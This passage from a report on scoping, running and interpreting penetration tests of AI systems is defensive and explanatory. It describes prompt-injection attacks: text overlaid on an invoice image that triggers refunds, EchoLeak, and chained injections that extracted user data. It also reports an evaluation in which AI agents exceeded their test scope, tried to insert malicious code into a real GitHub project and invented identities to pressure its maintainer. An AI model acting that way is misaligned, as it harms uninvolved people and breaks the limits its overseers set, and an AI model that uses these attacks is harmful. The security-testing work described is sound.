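| Interfaces | How browsers, other programs and other agents treat the output | Output that looks harmless as text but runs as code elsewhere |
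| Hosting | Keys, access rights, and whether the agent can alter its own logs | Conventional break-ins and attacks that erase their traces |

The tools row shows how testers can check the controls around the model separately from the model itself. Suppose the office assistant has instructions never to send out the payroll file. The testers bypass the model and send the mail tool a command to attach that file. If the tool attaches it, the firm has been relying on the model to follow its instructions, which an injection might override. OWASP recommends testing tools directly like this. Software with fixed rules responds the same way each time, so this test needs few repetitions, and the testers can spend more of their time on the model.

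What is worth testing depends on which parts of the system a company owns. Schellman notes that a company using a provider's model over the internet relies on the provider to secure its servers, but still has to protect its own access keys, handle the model's output safely and monitor use. A company that hosts a model itself must also check who can access it. If the company trained or fine-tuned the model, the testers should examine the training data and check whether the model leaks it.

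The customer can't authorise an attack on a provider's model. NIST advises that testers usually need the owner's written consent when part of the target is on a third party's network or on a system shared between organisations. A hosted model is usually shared by many customers, so a test that overloads it could affect all of them. The provider may also set conditions, such as leaving its own filters switched on, which prevents the testers from finding out what the model would do without them. If the provider refuses permission, the testers can replace the model with a script that issues the most damaging commands the model could produce. This shows how much damage the other controls would prevent, but not how easily an attacker could make the real model issue those commands.

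### Access, environment and time

NIST distinguishes outsider tests from insider tests. Outsiders start with little more than the target's network addresses and public information, while insiders get an account and the information that someone in that position would have. Testers who start with little information may spend days learning what a patient attacker would eventually know, which leaves them less time to find weaknesses. Testers with the design documents work faster, but they can't tell how long an outsider would need to find the same weakness.

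Testers of an AI system also need its logs, even when they play an outsider. An attack can make an assistant forward a file while it returns a polite summary of an email. Someone on the team, though not necessarily the person writing the attacks, has to see the logs of the assistant's tool use, or the testers will count that attack as a failure.

The owner also decides which staff to tell about the test. NIST allows administrators to set their monitoring systems to ignore the testers' addresses, but then the test can't show whether anyone would notice an attack. Advance notice can also make a system look safer than it is, because administrators sometimes tighten the settings for the test and loosen them afterwards. A covert test avoids both problems, but it still needs senior management's approval and a plan for handling staff reports of the attack, so that nobody calls in outside investigators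 by mistake.

Testing on a copy of the system protects real data and keeps the service running. NIST warns that copies usually differ from the live system in ways that hide vulnerabilities, and OWASP tells testers to match the live model version, prompts, tools and permissions. Even a copy with identical software can give misleading results if it holds different data. For example, a planted document may come up in every search of an index of fifty invented files but might never appear among 100,000 real ones.

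The advantage of testing a copy of the system is that testers can reset it between attempts. Without a reset, text planted in one attempt may cause the next to succeed, and the testers will credit the wrong attack. On a live system, testers have to remove what they planted, and deleting the file may not be enough. OWASP recommends checking that deleted documents also disappear from the search index and any stored results. The same check should cover the documents testers planted, since an employee might otherwise retrieve a hostile one weeks after the test.

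Time limits on a test favour the defender, because real attackers have no fixed end date. They especially restrict testing of attacks that develop slowly. OWASP advises testing long conversations separately because a model that withstands an attack in the first message may fail by the tenth. A short test may also miss simple variations. NVISO describes a chatbot that had passed its owner's tests for keeping its standing instructions secret. Two days after launch, a user extracted them with an untested variation on a known trick.

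How long a result stays valid also differs for AI systems. Because penetration tests are costly and risky, NIST considered that one a year might be enough. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that an AI system can change too much between yearly tests, as its owners update the model, rewrite prompts and add tools. A reasonable compromise is to keep the yearly test and rerun its successful attacks after every important change. NIST notes that a retest can confirm a fix only if it repeats the original test exactly. If the provider has replaced the model since the original test, the testers can't tell whether the fix or the new model stopped the attack.

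### Permitted methods and exclusions

The parties also list what the testers may do. NIST wants them to state prohibited activities in a way that "leaves no room for interpretation", including whether testers may create or alter files. For an AI system, Allahbakhsh and colleagues say the parties should also decide whether testers may inject prompts, edit documents that the system retrieves, create fake support tickets, poison test data and trigger tools. Without these permissions, cautious testers may attack only the servers. LevelBlue adds query budgets, procedures for undoing changes, and limits on what agents may do during the test.

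Human approval is often the last control before an agent acts. OWASP recommends testing whether false urgency or a flood of requests makes reviewers approve actions they would normally reject. Owners may be reluctant to let testers deceive their staff, but if they exclude these tests from the scope, they can't count human approval as a tested control.

In NIST's example, a payroll database is too important to risk in a particular kind of test, so the owner puts it on an exclusion list. This works when the testers choose every target, but less well when they attack an agent that chooses some of its own. The agent could open the payroll database in response to an injected instruction, even if the testers never touch it. The owner therefore has to enforce the exclusion by restricting what the agent can access.

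### When the system under test reaches outsiders

A July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what can happen without such a limit. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, which evaluated how well AI agents could attack simulated networks. The models were the attackers, so this was not a penetration test of an AI product, but both kinds of test can reach beyond their intended targets. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

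Seven models made 122 runs, and in ten of them agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

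AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. The isolation protected AISI but not the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part in a test. A conventional scope mainly restricts the testers, but in this case the agents exceeded it.

Unclear instructions were part of the cause. AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people, and in some runs a mistake in the task made it appear unsolvable within the intended limits. But agents also went outside the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed, so correcting the task would probably not have been enough. An explicit ban might have helped, but blocking connections does not rely on the agents following instructions.

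One agent also left public messages, accounts and files on GitHub, which later agents found and used. Resetting the test machines between runs could not have removed this material. The runs were therefore not independent, and nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would do the same thing.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until the 28th, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. It now plans to monitor evaluations as they run, control network access more finely, and require a justification before giving agents internet access.

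A scope should list the network destinations the system may reach, and the testers should block the rest. Allowing a whole website may be too permissive, because an agent that needs to download tools from the site might also be able to post malicious code there. The testers can keep local copies of the tools, or allow downloads and block posting.

These restrictions limit what a test can reveal. AISI would not have learned that the agents would target strangers if the connection had been closed. A simulated code site, with testers playing the maintainers, would provide some of the same information, but an agent might behave differently if it recognised the simulation. AISI still can't say when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

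### Success criteria and the objective-driven proposal

Testers need to agree beforehand on what counts as success. Allahbakhsh and colleagues, who proposed in July 2026 to count induced behaviour as penetration, judge success by operational objectives, the outcomes a system should preserve even under attack. They illustrate their six-step workflow with the assistant for security staff described at the start of this report.

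The testers first define a testable objective, such as that the assistant must not downgrade, close or leave out a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague to test. Next, they list the behaviour that affects this objective, such as summaries, severity ratings and changes to tickets. They then identify how an attacker could influence that behaviour. In the example, the attacker has no account and can't see the assistant's instructions, but can affect web pages, file names, email headers and other text that the assistant reads.

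Fourth, the testers write the failure criteria. The attack succeeds if, for instance, the severity rating falls below the level at which an analyst would see the incident, or the summary omits signs of a break-in. A clumsy sentence or a rating that an analyst would merely dispute doesn't count. Fifth, they run a known alert several times without hostile text and then several times with it, and record the settings, retrieved material and tool commands. Finally, they report the evidence that connects the attacker's action to the failure.

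Testers need the comparison run because models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. If the assistant downgrades the alert in 2 of 20 ordinary runs and 9 of 20 runs with hostile text, the testers can attribute only about seven of the nine downgrades to the attack.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues did not run this test, so the example shows how to define a success but is not evidence that the workflow finds more weaknesses than other methods. The example does cover a failure that a list of servers and accounts would leave out.

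A wider definition makes the scope harder to define, because a firm can count its servers but not all the ways an assistant might mislead someone. The proposed definition includes behaviour that "materially contributes" to a failure, so the owner and the testers could argue about whether a misleading summary or a careless analyst caused a missed incident. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are hard to specify because they depend on context and partly on value judgements.

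The amount of testing also grows quickly with the scope. Four objectives, six points of entry and three attacker profiles make 72 combinations. Testing each for half a day would take 36 working days, and a fifth objective would add another nine.

The parties can set the scope by choosing a few objectives and defining an observable failure for each. They can also name someone to settle disputes. Testers can report anything else as an observation outside the agreed criteria. The parties can also mark each of the Cloud Security Alliance's 12 categories as in or out of scope. A closed list will still miss harms that nobody thought to name, and a conventional scope that lists servers has the same limitation.

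The proposal seems most useful as an addition to conventional criteria, for systems whose output people act on. It adds little when conventional criteria already cover the harm. For the office assistant, theft of the customer list and unauthorised access to the payroll file would count as successes in any penetration test. Conventional criteria might miss the payment fraud, because the assistant may do no more than pass on false bank details in a message it has permission to send.

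### Stopping rules and reporting

NIST asks the parties to set criteria for halting a test and a process for restarting it. They should decide in advance what happens if the testers damage something or find a real intruder. They can also require testers to stop before a harmful action, which protects the owner but leaves the last part of the attack untested. For example, if testers stop once false bank details reach the accounts department, they can't show whether the bank would have blocked the payment.

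An agent needs a faster stopping mechanism than a human tester does. AISI responded within an hour, which was quick for an investigation, but an assistant with access to a mailbox could send thousands of messages in that time. Someone should be able to disconnect the agent's tools immediately, and automatic limits should apply when nobody is watching.

The parties should agree on the contents of the report before the test, because testers can't later reconstruct information they didn't record. NIST recommends logging the time, tool and commands for every test, and telling the owner about critical vulnerabilities as soon as the testers find them. For an AI system, the log should also include the model version, settings, retrieved documents and number of attempts. If the report lists only successful attacks, the owner can't tell whether a component resisted attack or was never attacked. The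 report and logs need protection, since they describe how to break into the system.

### A scope for the office assistant

The firm with the office assistant could fit its scope on one page. The right-hand column shows which part of the earlier threat model each line comes from. A campaign is one attacker's full set of attempts, such as the outside sender's ten emails.

| Item | Agreed terms | Basis in the threat model |
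|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the assistant can keep its power to send mail | Outgoing mail should contain only what employees meant to send |
| Approach | Threat-led, plus direct checks of the mail tool and search index | Three attackers with stated goals; file permissions protect the payroll file |
| In scope | Assistant, its instructions and memory, mail filters, search index, mail tool | Each could help an attacker get from an email or request to an asset |
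| Permission | Written consent from the vendor and the model's provider | The firm depends on both companies |
| Access | An outside mailbox, an ordinary employee account, and the mailbox of an invented supplier; a separate observer reads the logs | One starting point for each attacker |
| Environment | 20 campaigns per attacker on a copy, with a reset after each; then one on the live system with decoy files | The fraud group can rehearse on a copy; the outside sender has to pass the real filters |
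| Time | Four weeks; each live campaign has 10 outside emails, 50 employee requests in one week, or 3 supplier emails | The attackers' budgets |
| Methods | Hostile text in emails and attachments, requests to the assistant, direct commands to the mail tool; no telephone calls to staff | Email and employee requests are the attackers' points of entry |
| Exclusions | Real customer and payroll files, real suppliers' accounts, the vendor's servers, deliberate overload | Decoys replace the real files; the fraud group's profile begins after it has taken over a supplier's account |
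| Limits on the assistant | Test accounts can open only test files, and can send mail only to test mailboxes and the accounts department | The attackers want the assistant to disclose data or send mail |
| Success | Decoy customer data leaves without approval; decoy payroll text reaches an ordinary account; or accounts staff receive false bank details and nobody intervenes before the next payment run | The three attackers' goals |
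| Stopping | Stop on success, on mail to any other address, on signs of a real intruder, or if the service fails; a named manager can disconnect the mail tool and must approve any restart | Payment details must stay correct and the service must keep running |
| Reporting | Serious findings on the same day; a final report with attempts, successes and settings for each attacker, and a list of untested threats | The firm recorded a corrupt administrator and a tampered vendor update as gaps |

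Only the named manager and the finance director know the dates of the live campaigns. The finance director holds any payment to the testers' account number, so the accounts staff can react normally without putting money at risk.

Some of these terms limit what the test can measure. The firm wants the assistant to stay available on busy days but has excluded deliberate overload from the test, so the report should list availability as untested. The test also can't show how easily the fraud group could take over a supplier's account, because no real supplier has agreed to take part.

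The number of campaigns also limits the conclusions. If all 20 of the outside sender's campaigns on the copy fail, the true success rate for those attacks could still be as high as about 14% per campaign, at 95% confidence. The single live campaign adds almost nothing to that estimate. It is mainly useful for showing whether the real mail filters stop the emails before the assistant reads them.

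## What penetration test findings show about security

Once the testers deliver their findings, the owner has to confirm each flaw, find its cause, decide how urgent it is and check that the repair works. These steps are harder with an AI system, because its outputs vary.

### From observation to retest

*Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), an article by Kroll, a company that sells security tests, describes a retailer's refund system. Customers upload a picture of a receipt or invoice, and an AI model checks it against the purchase records. The system then pays the refund or passes the case to staff. Kroll's testers placed text over the image of an invoice, and the system approved the refund immediately.

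Suppose testers of a similar system repeat this attack ten times, each in a fresh session, and it works three times. They should report a confirmed flaw, with the attack succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, and give the model version and settings. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so 30% is a rough estimate. Even a 30% rate is serious when an attacker can easily try again. At that rate, a fraudster who submitted five doctored invoices would have an 83% chance of at least one refund, if the attempts were independent.

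As with the downgraded alert, the testers also need comparison runs, here with the same invoices but without the added text. If none of ten comparison runs leads to a refund, that is still fairly weak evidence that the text caused the three refunds in the ten attack runs. Even if the text made no difference, all three refunds would fall among the attack runs about 11% of the time. With six refunds in 20 attack runs and none in 20 comparison runs, the chance of such a split drops to 1%.

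NVISO suggests fixing the random seed and setting the temperature to zero to make penetration tests easier to repeat. This helps developers compare versions, but the reported success rate should be measured at the settings the deployed system uses. An attack that works three times in ten at those settings might work every time or never at temperature zero.

Next, the owner needs the root cause. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Microsoft where the root cause was simple. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program, and a malicious file could make the service send requests to internal computers. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The isolation should also limit the damage from the next flaw in FFmpeg.

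The cause is less clear when a model obeys a hostile instruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers who get one harmful response don't know how likely it is to recur, why it happened or which other wordings would work. In the refund example, the owner could attribute the failure to the model following text in images, or to the software letting the model decide which cases skip human review, and each diagnosis leads to a different repair.

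A filter that blocks the testers' exact words would stop their attack but leave both causes in place. A fraudster could rephrase the text, as a user did to get past the chatbot NVISO tested. A filter that checks only typed messages would also miss the image. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that usually refused illegal requests in typed text but often complied when the same kind of instruction appeared on an image. A stronger repair would be a fixed rule that sends every refund above £50 to a member of staff, regardless of the model's output. Fraudsters could still fool the model, but each successful attack would cost the retailer much less.

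A retest should therefore include the original attack and new wordings of it, preferably written by someone who has not seen the repair. It also needs enough runs to show whether the repair worked. If the repair did nothing and the attack's true success rate is 30%, the attack would fail in all ten of ten runs only 3% of the time. If the true rate is 7%, that would happen 48% of the time, and the testers would need 42 failed attacks in a row to bring the chance below 5%. The testers should also check that honest customers still get their refunds.

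### Severity scores

System owners rarely fix everything at once, so testers rank findings by severity. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on answers to a fixed set of questions. Scores below 4.0 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

Experts can disagree about the severity of even a well-documented flaw. EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider extract private data without the user doing anything. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), Microsoft fixed it, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores for it, 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from NIST.

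Both organisations judged that the attack was simple, worked over a network, needed no account and could expose highly confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the harm could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data. Under the CVSS formula, adding only the spread of harm would raise NIST's score to 8.6, and adding only the data alteration would raise it to 8.2.

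Such disagreements are common. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) compares the two organisations' ratings of 40 vulnerabilities on eight components each, and 57 of the 320 pairs of ratings (17.8%) differ. Assessing the severity of traditional vulnerabilities therefore seems a little harder than Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest when they say it is usually straightforward.

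CVSS also has no component for how often an attack works, or for how much freedom an AI agent has to act on a bad instruction. OWASP tries to account for the agent's freedom in its AI vulnerability scoring system, AIVSS, now at version 0.8:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F/10) × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

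In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. This finding has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The table shows OWASP's result and two variations on the finding, all with T at 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Deployment | F | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory, full logs, goals that the assistant cannot change | 3.5 | 4.8 (Medium) |
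| OWASP's example | 6.5 | 7.1 (High) |
| OWASP's example plus powerful tools, full autonomy and links to many agents | 9.0 | 9.0 (Critical) |

It makes sense for the score to depend on deployment, because a misled assistant with powerful tools can do more damage. The exact numbers are harder to defend. All ten factors have equal weight, so poor logging adds as much as access to powerful tools. An assessor might also count the tools twice, since OWASP says to consider the agent's reach when calculating the CVSS score. Unpredictable behaviour raises F, so a flaw in an erratic system can score higher than the same flaw in a system where the attack works every time.

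AIVSS scores also bunch at the top. Under CVSS, OWASP's ten examples fall into all four bands, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High, which gives an owner less help in deciding what to fix first. OWASP calls the mitigation values provisional. It also rightly warns against averaging scores, because the steps between them are not equal, but the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies numbers that have the same problem.

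### Grading jailbreaks

A jailbreak can be severe even if it doesn't breach any computer system, because the harm depends on what the model then helps the user do. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working with Anthropic on the scale.

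The scale has four parts. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available, and breadth is how many different tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores.

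Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe at the time if it let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak scores zero today, even though the model behaves identically, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The score can also change while the model and rival tools stay the same. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum once someone posts it online. This is useful for deciding how quickly to respond, but a low score may only mean that the jailbreak hasn't been made public yet. Anthropic also has an interest in how people grade jailbreaks of its own models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally and assess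 their severity, which would reduce that conflict of interest.

### How much testers differ

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, provide unusually good evidence that testers don't reliably find the same flaws. Without that consistency, an owner can't reliably compare two systems by counting findings. In the study, ten professionals attacked the same live university network, which had about 8,000 computers and other devices. Each received $2,000 and the same instructions, and could actively work for up to ten hours over four days.

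Each professional made between 3 and 13 valid reports, for a total of 69 reports of 49 different vulnerabilities. Eight people found a way to take control of a Windows machine without a password, and six found a management server that still had its default password. These two vulnerabilities account for 14 reports, which leaves 55 for the other 47, so at least 39 vulnerabilities were each reported by only one person.

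The researchers also ran AI agents, including their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other models. Its better version came second overall, with 9 valid submissions out of 11, and the other version had 6 out of 11. These agents used 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the ranking is out of date. Some of the researchers work for Gray Swan, and OpenAI helped to fund the study.

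The differences between people and agents show that a missed flaw is not necessarily hard to exploit. ARTEMIS missed the Windows flaw because it struggled with graphical interfaces. But it used a command-line tool to break into an older management server that no human tester got into, because their browsers wouldn't load the server's outdated page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. One of the strongest human testers noted a user directory worth investigating but never went back to it, while others reported it as a vulnerability.

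Severity ratings varied too. Three testers reported that anyone could read a user directory without logging in. One rated this Informational, one Medium and one High. The final ratings were Critical for two of the reports and Low for the third. The servers may have differed, and at least one tester had also found login details, so the ratings probably varied partly because the testers had demonstrated different things.

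The choice of scoring rule also changed the ranking. Lin and colleagues gave points for both technical difficulty and severity, which put a tester with 8 findings ahead of one with 13. On severity alone, the tester with 13 came first and the overall winner fell to fourth. Counts depend on how testers divide their findings. One tester listed outdated versions of the same Dell management product as three critical findings, where another might have reported one.

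Lin and colleagues gave testers less time to find flaws than the one or two weeks that real tests usually last. The university's IT staff knew about the study and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Ten people were too few to test statistically which kinds of tester do better.

The target was also not an AI system. Most of the flaws were weak passwords, outdated software and wrong permissions, which a second tester can usually confirm. A single AI application is much smaller than this network, so two teams' findings might overlap more. But an attack on it can be worded in unlimited ways, and skill seems to matter at least as much. One participant's success in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues suggests this. The study's exact numbers don't apply to AI systems, but an owner should still expect another tester to find different flaws.

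### Can a test show that a system is good?

Gary McGraw, who writes on software security, has called security testing tools a "badness-ometer". Its scale runs from "bad" to "unknown" and never reaches "good", which matches Herley's point about failed attacks. The same limit applies to human testers, and it remains after the owner has repaired every finding, because the repairs cover only what the testers noticed. Feffer and Sinha (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on "security theater".

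McGraw is right about this, but a clean test can still rule out some kinds of badness. All ten professionals in the study by Lin and colleagues found at least one critical vulnerability. If a similar tester had spent ten hours on another network and found none, its owner could reasonably conclude that it was better protected than the university's. But the average tester found only about 14% of the known flaws. A short test can therefore be good at detecting very weak systems while missing most of their flaws.

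Defenders of penetration testing also reply that repeated tests with a stable scope show a trend. If testers have the same access and time each year and find 12 flaws, then 7, then 3, the system has probably improved, even if nobody can say how secure it is. This seems right in principle, but the counts can vary a lot by chance. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the fall from 12 to 7 is only a little more than one standard error. Changing testers can have a larger effect. Two professionals in the study found 13 and 3 vulnerabilities on the same network, so an owner who hired the first and then the second might have wrongly attributed the drop to a security programme.

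Using the same team each time removes some of this variation, but the team may run out of ideas or get better at attacking that system. The trend would be more informative if the owner tracked the count along with the time taken to reach a fixed goal, such as the payroll file, and the number of old flaws that have come back. The owner of an AI system also needs to record model updates, since one update can remove some flaws and add others.

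### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The owner of a system can also hire two teams to test it separately, because the overlap between their findings suggests how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Say that team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 10 must be half of 20. In general,

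N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number both found. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain unseen. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. An approximate 95% range for the total runs from the 16 already found to about 25.

The method assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. This is rarely true, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find. The table shows a hypothetical system with 50 flaws that would produce almost the same result.

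| | Flaws | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 10 | 8 (80%) | 7 (70%) | 5.6 |
| Hard flaws | 40 | 4 (10%) | 3 (7.5%) | 0.3 |
| Total | 50 | 12 | 10 | 5.9 |

The formula again gives a total of about 20 flaws, but there are 50, and the teams have missed 34 of them. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the easy flaws, so the teams look thorough even though they have found only about a sixth of the hard ones.

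The bias can also be written as a formula. Let p and q be the chances that teams A and B find a given flaw, with p̄ and q̄ as their averages over all the flaws. The expected overlap is

m = N × [p̄ × q̄ + cov(p, q)]

The covariance, cov(p, q), is positive when the same flaws tend to be easy for both teams to find. This increases m and lowers the estimate. If one team specialises in prompt injection and the other in servers, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high.

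The findings that Lin and colleagues list show both the bias and the instability. Two of the professionals found eight and seven flaws and, judging by the titles, had three in common. The formula gives a total of about 19 flaws, but the ten professionals together found 49. The two people who found 13 each appear to have had none in common, so the formula would require dividing by zero. An owner can treat a two-team estimate as a rough minimum if both teams have similar skills, and a small overlap as a warning that many flaws remain.

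The teams also need to agree on what counts as one flaw. Suppose team A lists six wordings that trick a refund system and team B lists four others that trick the same system. The teams share no findings if each wording counts as a flaw, but they share one if wordings with the same root cause are counted together. Grouping findings by cause makes the estimate more meaningful, but the cause is often uncertain for AI systems.

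### Published findings and repairs

Microsoft has published the largest review of testing practice for generative AI. Its AI red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple, hand-written attacks often worked as well as attacks that need the model's gradients, and that the most effective attacks combined several weaknesses. In one operation, testers used a prompt injection in a less common language to discover the system's internal functions. They used a second injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, then ran the script to extract private user data.

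The review doesn't give the number of findings, their severity or the share that Microsoft fixed. It also covers harms such as gender bias, where no attacker is involved. Microsoft was testing its own products and chose which five cases to describe, so the review is good evidence that these flaws occur but can't show how common they are.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". They recommend repeating rounds of attack and repair until an attack costs more than the attacker would gain, but warn that a repair can introduce new risks. Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models. The company sells security products and benefits from the idea that security needs continual work, but the earlier results on adaptive attacks support the same conclusion.

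Testing companies publish even less precise figures. Kroll reports that it carried out more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI in 2025 and "frequently" found prompt injection, but it gives no rate. NVISO, which also sells tests, cites figures from HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. These figures show that valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% in 2025 and valid reports of all AI vulnerabilities by 210%. The increases could come from more AI products, more people looking or more companies offering rewards, so they don't show that the average system became less secure.

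Good data on repairs is even scarcer. The university fixed every vulnerability found in the study by Lin and colleagues before they published, but its IT staff were working closely with the researchers, and most of the flaws could be fixed by conventional means. Kroll describes several flaws in its clients' AI systems but doesn't say how many the clients repaired.

A repair rate would also need a definition. Suppose an owner marks 15 of 20 findings as closed. On retest, nine of the original attacks no longer work, but new wordings still get past three of those nine repairs. The owner could report a repair rate of 75%, 45% or 30%. The last figure is the most relevant to security because an attacker can change the wording.

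## How scores and penetration tests are used in release, purchasing and law

Even when an owner knows a system's attack success rate and has fixed the flaws testers found, the decision whether to use the system also depends on how often attackers will try, how much harm the other controls will stop, and how much harm the owner can accept.

### The office assistant's exposure

Suppose the firm with the office assistant receives 10,000 hostile messages a month, or 50 for each of its 200 employees. Each message has a 0.1% chance of making the assistant do what the attacker wants. The firm's other controls, such as limits on the mail tool and the accounts department's call to the supplier, stop 95% of successful attacks before they do harm. Then

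successful attacks = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 a month

harmful events = 10 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5 a month

If the events are independent, the chance of at least one in a month is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. The firm should expect six over a year and is almost certain to have at least one.

These figures are illustrative, and each rests on an assumption that needs its own evidence.

| Assumption | Where evidence could come from | How it could be wrong |
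|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hostile messages reach the assistant each month | Mail logs (neither instrument) | Nobody recognises some hostile messages |
| Each succeeds 0.1% of the time | A robustness score per attempt, for this configuration | Attackers use better attacks than the testers did |
| Messages succeed or fail independently | The log of the robustness test | Attackers send one message to many people |
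| Other controls stop 95% of successes | A penetration test with enough repeats to give a rate | Someone who can fool the assistant may also know how to avoid the alerts |
| Every harmful event matters equally | The severity of the penetration test's findings | A diverted payment costs more than a leaked menu |
| Nothing changes during the month | Records of updates (neither instrument) | The vendor replaces the model |

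The 95% figure is probably the hardest to measure, because a penetration test rarely includes enough successful attacks. Testers can get more trials by having a script issue commands in place of the model. But even if the controls stopped all 20 scripted commands, the share they miss could still be 14%, as with the 20 campaigns in the firm's scope. That would mean an average of 1.4 harmful events a month and a 75% chance of at least one.

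The 0.1% success rate is also sensitive to the mix of attacks. Rehberger's finished attacks on Claude Code succeeded at least 60% of the time. If only 1% of the messages to the firm used attacks this reliable, there would be about 70 successes a month instead of 10, and the chance of a harmful event would rise to 97%.

Dependence between messages can concentrate harmful events in fewer months without changing the average. Suppose the 10,000 messages come from 100 campaigns of 100 identical messages, and one campaign in 1,000 always works while the rest never do. The firm should still expect 0.5 harmful events a month, but the chance of having any in a given month falls to about 9%, and a month with any averages about five.

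The firm can also work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept. To keep the chance of a harmful event below 10% a month, with the same volume and controls, it needs attacks on the assistant to succeed no more than about 0.02% of the time. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 14,000 independent attacks with no successes. If the firm improved its other controls so that they stopped 99% of successful attacks, a success rate of 0.1% would be low enough, and it could show this with about 2,800 attacks. The firm may therefore reduce its risk more by spending money on limiting what the assistant can do than by spending it on measuring the assistant.

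### Safety cases

A calculation like this is easier to check when the owner states what it is meant to prove. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument for why the risk from a safety-critical system is acceptable. It has a main claim, an argument that breaks that claim into smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim.

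The firm might claim that the assistant, while it can send mail, has less than a 10% chance of causing a harmful event in any month. It would argue that it has identified the likely attackers, that the assistant seldom obeys them, that other controls stop most of the consequences, and that the firm will notice when any of this changes. A robustness score is evidence for the second of these points. A penetration test report is evidence for the third, and can disprove the first by uncovering a route that nobody had listed. With a 39% chance of harm, the main claim is false, so the firm would have to change something, perhaps by requiring a person to approve mail to new addresses.

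The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a similar process for developers to evaluate safeguards against misuse. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. Red-team exercises, static tests and automated attacks count as evidence. The process does not cover security against model theft, so a penetration test of the developer's network would have to support a separate argument.

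One of the institute's sample requirements is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyber attacks with the model, but no test could show that they do. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which institute staff helped to write, a hypothetical developer claims that an AI assistant with safeguards will not cause expected large-scale harm above a threshold, a claim that evidence could support.

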